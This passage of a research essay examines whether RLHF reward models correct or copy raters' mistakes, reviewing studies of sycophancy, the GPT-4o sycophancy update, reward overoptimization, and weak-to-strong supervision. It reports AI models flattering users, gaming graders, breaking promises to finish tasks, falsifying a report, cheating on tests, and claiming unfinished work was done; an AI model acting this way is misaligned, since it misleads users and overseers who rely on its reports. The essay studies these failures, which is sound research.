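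Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the question task, which they describe in a blog post for the ICLR conference, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each passage from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made at least 86% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

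Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the version with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the short passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

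The original researchers answered in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many training systems shorten texts this way, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent raters with no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable way to represent a weak rater, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the language model too. Weak-to-strong generalization needs a student that knows something its supervisor doesn't, and this student usually couldn't have known the answer.

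The programming result holds up better. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the reward was a fixed rule that built in the raters' habit of relying on simple tests, so the experiment couldn't test whether a reward model would generalize past that habit. It shows what can happen when a reward model learns a blind spot perfectly, but not how often that happens.

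### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. If the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with the mistake, although each could name the right poet when asked. When users questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

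To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, such as how truthful each reply was. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies.

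Sharma and colleagues next used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model.

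The reward model had learned a preference for sycophantic replies, which seems to have made it less accurate than it could have been. When the researchers started the conversation with a user's one-sentence request for truthful answers, it selected fewer of these replies.

Newer evidence suggests that raters reward flattery less than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. In Anthropic's comparisons, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

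Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when they made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and the company's instructions to them therefore make a large difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could learn that agreement itself earns the reward, even though the agreement in the data was justified.

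### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why a GPT‑4o update made the model sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

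This is often treated as a failure of RLHF, and it was certainly a failure of training on human approval. But the clicks came from ordinary users reacting to replies about their own lives, not from paid raters following instructions. The main signal had apparently been correcting for the preference that those clicks rewarded. OpenAI says its rewards come from many sources and doesn't break that signal down, so we can't tell how much raters contributed to the correction.

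OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI judged it by measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users liked it, though some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

### What optimization adds

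A reward model can score nearly all answers correctly and still be a bad guide for training. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a flaw that causes the reward model to score them above all the others. Only about 2% of random pairs will include a flawed answer, so the reward model could choose correctly on 98% of pairs. But if we generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, we will get a flawed one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 500 answers, more than 99% of the time.

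Reinforcement learning does a similar kind of search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters, and trained other reward models to imitate its judgments. They then optimized language models against the imitations and checked the results with the gold model. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) summarizes their finding for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

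R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it trained on. R is the improvement in the gold score.

With α at 1 and β at 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), the improvement is 1.0 at a KL divergence of 1. It peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4, then falls to 0.98 at 25 and to zero at about 55. Beyond that, the model is worse than before training. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout. Under the formula, whatever the values of α and β, the improvement falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

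*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true score. Developers add a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point, but the penalty didn't prevent overoptimization in the 2022 experiments. At a given distance from the starting point, it raised the reward model's score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The 2024 study found that a curve of the same form fits these methods.

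Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones but overoptimized by about the same amount. So in these experiments, more capable language models weren't better at exploiting their reward models.

The gold model stood in for the raters, so a falling gold score means the raters would have liked the answers less. This is a different failure from learning the raters' mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues over-optimized their summarization model, it wrote summaries with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which no rater had asked for. New comparisons can correct that kind of error. But if raters consistently like something they shouldn't, the gold score keeps rising, and more comparisons reinforce the mistake.

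### Learning what the grader wants

A language model might also learn the more general rule of doing whatever the grader rewards. Its answers would be as good as an honest model's wherever the grader judged correctly, so ordinary tests couldn't distinguish the two.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

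In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference the documents made thus grew from 16 points to 78 over training. The researchers found a similar change in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

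They also made the same kind of comparison with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the effect on 14 coding tests, including the one with the promise. Across four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Conflicts among those three changed the models' behavior much less. The trend was strong in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

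None of this directly shows a model learning raters' mistakes. The documents described an automated grader, most of the tests were coding tasks, and the models were intermediate versions of o3 without safety training. The finding matters for RLHF because a model that follows its grader would copy the grader's mistakes even on tasks it wasn't trained on, as long as it could predict those mistakes. Such a model would be following the rule "say what these raters would say" from the earlier example with 20 labeled claims. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can strengthen a version of this rule.

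Predicting what graders want may also be a difficult behavior to remove, because a model that does it correctly gets full marks and leaves nothing to penalize in training. If developers penalize a dishonest answer, such a model could learn only that graders check for honesty in that situation.

### Whether this refutes the argument

In the same training run, a model can correct some of its raters' mistakes and learn others, so these cases don't refute the claim that RLHF generalizes past its raters. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with mixed labels, a single student corrected one kind of mistake and copied another. Claude 2's reward model preferred explained corrections to flattery on most misconceptions but had almost no preference on the hardest ones.

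Whether a reward model learns its raters' mistakes probably depends a lot on how raters choose when they miss a flaw. A rater who can't see that one program is broken has to choose on some other basis. If that basis varies from rater to rater, the labels on such pairs are mostly noise, which doesn't teach the model to prefer bugs, and the model can still apply what it learned from pairs with obvious bugs. If most raters fall back on the same cue, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user, the model has a simple pattern to copy. These cues are also easy to read from the text, whereas finding the bug requires understanding the program.

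A reward model can therefore be more accurate than its raters overall and still make the finished assistant worse in one respect, because reinforcement learning amplifies the mistakes the model learned from them. A small preference for agreement in the raters' comparisons could become a strong habit of flattery in the assistant, even if the reward model corrected many more mistakes than it copied.

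These cases give little support to the narrower claim that reward models correct mistakes raters make through lack of ability, but they don't test it well either. The programming experiment used a fixed rule in place of a reward model, and the question experiment hid the evidence from the student. Sycophancy is only partly due to lack of ability, since a rater who enjoys agreement may know that the reply is too kind. The misconceptions case comes closest to a good test, because the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. There, the reward model did worse on the hard cases, as people did.

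### Whether developers can fix these failures

One reply is that developers find such failures and correct them, so what matters is the model they end up with after several rounds. For example, OpenAI noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update within about two days of finishing the rollout, changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behavior block a launch. Developers can also change the data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often comparisons reward agreement with invalid claims and rebalancing them before training.

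This reply is convincing for failures that people can recognize once they look, such as flattery or the robot hand, which would have been obvious from another angle. It is less convincing for a program that passes every test its reviewers think of, because the people checking the finished model may have the same blind spots as the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check answers can be misled too. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model, but theirs did little better than chance on the programs from their RLHF model.

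We also hear only about the failures that someone noticed. A long list of corrected mistakes shows that developers can fix what they find, but not how many mistakes both they and the raters missed. Tests with known answers can show this because they don't depend on anyone's approval. In the programming experiment, the full set of tests caught the broken programs that people had approved. When nobody can check the work this way, developers have to rely on the model having learned the right lesson from its raters.

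## How much production training depends on going beyond its raters

A developer relies on its model going beyond its raters only where the raters' judgments still decide the training score. In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, a reward model fitted to those judgments scored every answer. Newer models also learn from automatic tests, other models that apply written principles, raters with AI help and experts' checklists. Some of these sources free the developer from the raters' limits, but with others the developer still relies on the model going beyond whoever or whatever judges it.

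### When a program gives the score

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible. A program that compares a math answer with the known one gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But a program mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so the guide leaves that to reward models.

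Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes in *Kimi K2* (2025) how it built verifiable rewards for its K2 model. It collected math and science questions and their answers from experts, public datasets and its own extraction software. For software engineering, it turned problem reports and proposed fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub into tasks with tests that a computer can run. The scores don't depend on raters' choices, so K2 could learn to solve problems that raters couldn't judge.

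This removes the dependence on raters for whatever the program checks. People still write many of the tests and answer keys, and code can pass an incomplete set of tests but fail on other inputs. Passing also doesn't mean that the code is readable or does what the user wanted, so someone still has to judge those qualities.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives some idea of where training still uses human judgment. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. The reinforcement learning used task-specific feedback as well as human preference and safety signals. Preferences presumably mattered most for the helpfulness and safety model, but we can't tell from a list of reward types how much each one shaped the final model.

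### When a model gives the label

When no program can check an answer, a model can compare answers in place of a rater. K2 does this for creative writing and open-ended questions by judging pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Some rubrics state the assistant's basic values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and some are instructions that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request.

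Before K2 could judge, Moonshot had to train it on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. Moonshot then kept updating K2's judgment during reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, expecting the improvement to carry over to tasks without an answer key.

Model-written labels therefore mostly shift the dependence on raters to the preference data that trained the judge. Moonshot needs far fewer human comparisons, but if the preference data taught K2 to favor long or agreeable answers, K2 will apply that preference to every pair it judges. Practice on mathematics might make K2 a more careful judge of arguments, but it is unlikely to remove a preference for flattery, because math problems neither reward nor penalize it. Moonshot's expectation also resembles easy-to-hard generalization, with checkable tasks in place of easy ones.

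Other developers seem to be moving the same way. According to Kili Technology, a data vendor, DeepSeek-V4 learned hard-to-verify tasks from a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation instead of producing only a score. This reduced the need for large-scale human annotation, though DeepSeek still needed rubric-guided evaluation data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programmed checks are useful in large-scale training.

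The human judgments can also be far removed from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, includes a stage called RLHF but collects no new human labels. It takes prompts from Anthropic's early crowdworker comparisons, ignores the crowdworkers' choices and scores new answers with an existing open reward model, so any human judgments behind those scores reach it secondhand. If that reward model had learned to correct its labelers' mistakes, Rufus-Air would benefit from weak-to-strong generalization without having raters of its own. It would also inherit any mistakes the reward model had copied, and its developers could not question the raters about them.

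### Raters with critics, and raters as critics

Giving raters an AI critic reduces how much training depends on the model going beyond them, because raters who have read a good critique make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's CriticGPT found errors in answers that ChatGPT's raters had called flawless. But raters then depend on the critic, and a bug that neither notices still produces a wrong label.

Critics were not very successful in one weak-to-strong experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hand-tuned four earlier methods, including one that trained the strong student to write critiques for its weak supervisor, and none had a PGR above 0.23 on chat preferences. But the supervisor was a half-billion-parameter model, and a person may be much better at using a critique.

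In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger model's answers and let the larger model decide how to revise them. A critic can be useful without knowing the answer, for example by asking whether a proof covers the case where a number is zero. A rater who couldn't choose reliably between two proofs might still ask that question.

On a test of following instructions, the larger model made 16 attempts at each prompt. At least one was correct for 77.8% of prompts without critiques and for 90.8% with them. When the researchers instead reused critiques that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where one existed for the prompt, the rate was still 88.0%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a second try. On graduate-level science questions, the content of the critiques seemed to matter more. The rates were 83.8%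 without critiques, 90.4% with them and 83.3% with the harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model to answer as it would after reading a critique, using only critiques that led to answers they knew were correct. That works for research on how critiques help, but a developer without an answer key couldn't filter the critiques this way.

### When experts write the checklist

Expert rubrics such as HealthBench's still need a grader, usually a model, to apply them. In the scoring rule that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe for health questions,

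score = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for explaining when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for naming a diagnosis without evidence. An answer that explains when to call an ambulance but guesses at a diagnosis scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. An answer that meets both positive criteria and avoids the guess scores 1.

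Plesner and colleagues tested how good the grader has to be. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, keeping the rubrics the same and changing only the model that applied them. Three leading models then scored the results. Grading 1,000 health tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 under the more thorough procedure used for the final scoring. On average, models trained with Gemma as the grader scored one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader for each test.

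Training with very weak graders could make a model worse. One such grader left the smallest Qwen3 model well below its score before training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also got worse when a copy of itself graded it, although the copy agreed with the reference graders about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on the hard health questions.

An expert's rubric thus reduces the skill that a grader needs, because the expert has already made many of the difficult judgments. Training still depends on the model going beyond its graders in whatever the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the base model. The trained model had apparently become better at meeting the criteria without becoming better overall, at least in the view of judges who weren't limited to those criteria.

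Developers can also have models write the rubrics, which gives up part of the benefit of expertise. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests such rubrics on questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. In one medical example, the evidence included no trials of whether a treatment prevented infection and gave no probability that it would. The rubric still scored an unsupported inference higher than an answer that stayed within the evidence, so a language model trained on that score would learn to guess.

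### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, almost as well as the company's own procedure had. Sonnet 5 didn't supply labels for Opus 4.8 to imitate, so the test is less clearly an example of weak-to-strong generalization in production than it sounds.

The test began with an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 designed sets of training examples for it. After each round of training, an automated audit called Petri tested the model in simulated conversations meant to bring out failures such as deception and sycophancy, and Sonnet 5 used the scores to plan its next attempt. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect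 one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used just over 2,000 examples from simple templates or public datasets.

In RLHF, the reward model trains to match a rater's verdicts, including any mistakes, and the rater never finds out whether a particular choice made the model better. Sonnet 5, however, could make a bad set of examples, see the audit score fall and throw the set away. Its mistakes mostly wasted time, because it used the audit score to decide what to keep.

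*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes related experiments on small open models, with further precautions. A monitor rejected any method that trained on data distilled from the AI researcher or a stronger model, so the small models couldn't improve just by copying a better model's answers. These experiments tested how well an AI could do research, which requires different skills from labeling.

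Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its student, Opus 4.8. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The result is therefore weak evidence about supervisors that are far behind their students.

A company that used this procedure in production would depend less on raters and more on the audit. Nothing in the procedure pushed Sonnet 5 to fix a kind of dishonesty that Petri didn't detect. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't improve behavior more generally, so they used several at once. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark, and it didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 50 attempts probably also made the result look a little better than it was.

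The result is still relevant to RLHF, because a small number of simple examples changed the model's behavior a great deal. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to behave well. The early version had received some alignment-related training, so what it had may not have come entirely from pretraining.

### Where a reward model's advantage comes from

Even where raters' choices still train a reward model, the model's advantage over the raters may have little to do with tasks they can't judge. The following example uses invented numbers because companies don't appear to publish real ones.

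Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They have the ability to judge 80 of the pairs and choose correctly on 90% of those. On the other 20 they are right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The reward model trained on their choices is right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second:

| | 80 pairs raters can judge | 20 pairs they can't | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters correct | 72 | 11 | 83 |
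| Reward model correct | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The company's reward model is five points more accurate than its raters, but only one of those points comes from pairs the raters couldn't judge. The other four come from pairs they could judge, where their mistakes were mostly slips that averaging can correct.

Even that one extra correct answer might come from averaging the raters' judgments. If raters had a 55% chance of being right on each difficult pair and made their mistakes independently, a large enough panel would get all 20 right. The reward model gets only 12, so either it averages badly or the raters share most of their mistakes. Averaging could still add one correct answer when most mistakes are shared, but the model could also have corrected a mistake that most raters would make.

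The total can also hide a failure. If the reward model had learned the raters' bad habits and was right on only 45% of the difficult pairs, it would get 9 of them right instead of 12. Its total would be 85, still two points above the raters', even though it was worse than they were at the judgments they found hardest.

The mix of tasks also affects how much training depends on going beyond the raters. If half the pairs were beyond the raters and every percentage stayed the same, the reward model would still be five points ahead, but half of that lead would come from the difficult pairs. So a company becomes more dependent on this kind of generalization when its users move from drafting emails to reviewing large programs, even if it changes nothing about its training.

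The raters might instead skip the 20 difficult pairs. If the reward model still got 12 right, it would have relied entirely on what it learned from the other 80. Guessing would give 10, so easy-to-hard transfer would add two correct answers. The company would then depend on generalization for every difficult pair, but not on the model contradicting any labels.

These totals count every pair equally, but a wrong choice about a drug dose can matter more than several wrong choices about tone. One point from difficult pairs could therefore help users more than four from easy ones.

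### Why are assistants good if reward models recover so little?

In the published tests on ChatGPT's comparison data, plain reward-model training usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model (PGR). Yet assistants answer most everyday questions well and write a great deal of working code. If their reward models hardly improve on raters who miss bugs, something else must explain the assistants' performance.

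Part of the answer is probably that raters are good enough on most prompts. A low PGR matters little when the gap between the raters and the ceiling is small. If raters are right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 96%, a reward model with a PGR of 10% falls only 5.4 points short of the ceiling. Free writing and brainstorming made up more than half of InstructGPT's comparison data, and most people can judge those reasonably well. This helps explain why models write good letters and summaries, but it is a weaker explanation of why they write good code.

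For code and mathematics, pretraining and automatic checks explain a model's performance better than going beyond its raters does. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A program can check the answers to both, and the model learned from thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with feedback on similar tasks. It could perform this well without good raters or a reward model that surpasses the raters.

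The fact that a model learned something in pretraining doesn't by itself refute the claim about RLHF, because weak-to-strong generalization often works by drawing out what the model already learned. If flawed comparisons led an assistant to use its knowledge of medicine, the comparisons still mattered and the assistant still went beyond them. Pretraining counts against the claim only if something else, such as a unit test or a sample answer, would have drawn out the same knowledge.

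Easy-to-hard transfer could explain more of the difference, because students in the weak-to-strong tests got unreliable labels on every kind of item, while raters can skip some of the comparisons they find too hard. But there is less evidence for such transfer when a reward model is used in reinforcement learning, and raters skip only the comparisons they recognize as too hard.

The tests could also underestimate production reward models, because they treated people's choices as the correct answers. Or they could overestimate them, because users keep asking for new things, so raters often face unfamiliar material. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that weak supervision becomes much less effective when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data, and that the student sometimes ends up worse than its supervisor.

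Assistants may also be worse than they seem at work that nobody can easily check. The judges who preferred a rubric-trained model only when they could see the rubric are a small example of how much a verdict can depend on the judge.

The most likely explanation combines the first two. Raters can judge most everyday requests, and automatic checks cover much of mathematics and programming. Neither works well for long research reports, plans and advice in specialized fields. If reward models went far beyond their raters, assistants should be clearly excellent at this work too, but this is where the evidence of their quality is weakest. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have finished large tasks when it had skipped parts of them, and Epoch AI's staff found that none of six leading models met the staff's standards. This is roughly what we would expect if production training benefited from weak-to-strong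 generalization but didn't depend on it for most of what assistants do well.

### Two conclusions for research

One could conclude from this that separate weak-to-strong methods aren't worth much effort, because ordinary training already gets most of the benefit. The Claude Sonnet 4 trial fits this view, since a method that worked well on public data produced no clear improvement in Anthropic's production system. The confidence term also helped little in EleutherAI's open models.

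Jan Leike's experience also gives the view some support. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls worrying in early 2025 about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. He says the internal memo he wrote about this at Anthropic "didn't age well".

But a method that fails to improve on ordinary training doesn't prove that ordinary training works. Both may fail on the same items, and a score based on raters' choices can't show those shared failures. In Leike's example, Anthropic also intervened, finding the deception in early versions of Opus 4 and reducing most of it before release.

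The opposite conclusion is that developers rely on an effect they neither measure nor control. In the invented example, a company that looked only at overall accuracy would see 88% or 85%, both better than its raters, and wouldn't know whether its reward model was right on 60% or 45% of the difficult pairs. It also couldn't choose between those outcomes directly, because they depend on what the model learned in pretraining and on which cues the raters use when they are unsure. A new base model or a new group of raters could change the result without anyone noticing.

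This is too strong as a description of developers in general, because they test finished models for many kinds of failure, as the Opus 4 case shows. It is more convincing to say that companies don't appear to publish, and may not measure, how reward models perform on items that raters get wrong because they lack the skill to judge them.

The first view implies that researchers should stop trying to raise PGR and work on problems where ordinary training is known to fail, while the second implies that they should measure the effect before relying on it further. Measuring is the better place to start, because the first view depends on a measurement that nobody has published. New methods have also become cheap to find. Wen, Qiu and colleagues paid about $22 an hour for each of the AI agents that found theirs, and they now see designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck.

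### Tests that would decide

A company could begin by auditing a sample of the comparisons its raters have already judged in the normal way. Specialists would work out the right answers, with as much time as they need and permission to run code. The company would then score both the raters and the reward model against those answers, keeping the audited pairs out of the reward model's training data.

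The company could separate slips from lack of ability by giving each pair to ten more raters with the same background and time limit. If one of the ten chooses the worse answer, the original mistake was probably a slip. If eight do, the pair is probably too hard for these raters. A reward model that got many of these harder pairs right would be going beyond its raters' ability.

Such an audit would need a fairly large sample. Suppose the reward model is right on 60% of the difficult pairs and raters on 55%, and the two differ on 30% of them. With 200 difficult pairs, the standard error of the five-point difference would be about 3.9 points, too large to rule out chance. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 1.7 points. If only a fifth of all comparisons are difficult, a random sample would need about 5,000 pairs to include 1,000 difficult ones, so the company should choose more pairs from subjects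 where it expects raters to struggle.

Specialists don't always agree either, as the TASTE benchmark showed for research proposals. Code and mathematics are better places to start, because tests and proof checkers can settle many disputes.

A stronger test would train current models with deliberately unskilled raters. The company would start several copies of one base model on the same prompts and the same pairs of answers, changing only the source of the choices:

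- Specialists label one copy's data.
- People with no training in the subject label another's.
- A third copy gets the correct labels with random mistakes added, until they are as inaccurate as the unskilled raters' labels.
- A fourth gets labels that the base model writes from a short description of what a good answer is.

The company would put each copy through the full process, including reinforcement learning, then grade the finished assistants with automatic tests or a separate group of specialists.

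If the assistant trained by unskilled raters did as well on difficult tasks as the one trained by specialists, ordinary RLHF would be able to overcome its raters' lack of ability. If it did worse than the assistant trained on random mistakes, the pattern of the raters' errors would be causing harm beyond what their number explains. If the assistant trained on the model's own labels did as well as the others, human choices would have added little, and the improvement would have come mainly from pretraining and the short description.

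Plesner and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for this because they changed the grader and measured the finished student. One of their graders agreed with the reference graders more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37 on the full set of health questions, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok. Measuring the accuracy of the labels would have ranked these two graders in the wrong order. However, their graders had detailed rubrics, and most were larger than the models they trained. Unskilled raters would need to work without a rubric, or the test would measure the skill of whoever wrote the rubric.

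The final grading should include subjects that the unskilled raters couldn't judge. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models satisfied their weak supervisors on prompts the supervisors understood but remained misaligned on the rest. An average over both kinds of prompt could hide that failure, as the reward model's total did in the invented example.

A cheaper experiment would measure dependence more directly. An assistant would write four answers to each of several hundred difficult prompts. A panel of ordinary raters and the reward model would each independently select the best answer, and specialists would grade both selections. If the reward model's selections were no better than the panel's, the company would lose little by replacing its reward model with one that only reproduced the panel's majority. If they were much better, the difference would measure how much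 the product gains from a reward model that goes beyond its raters.
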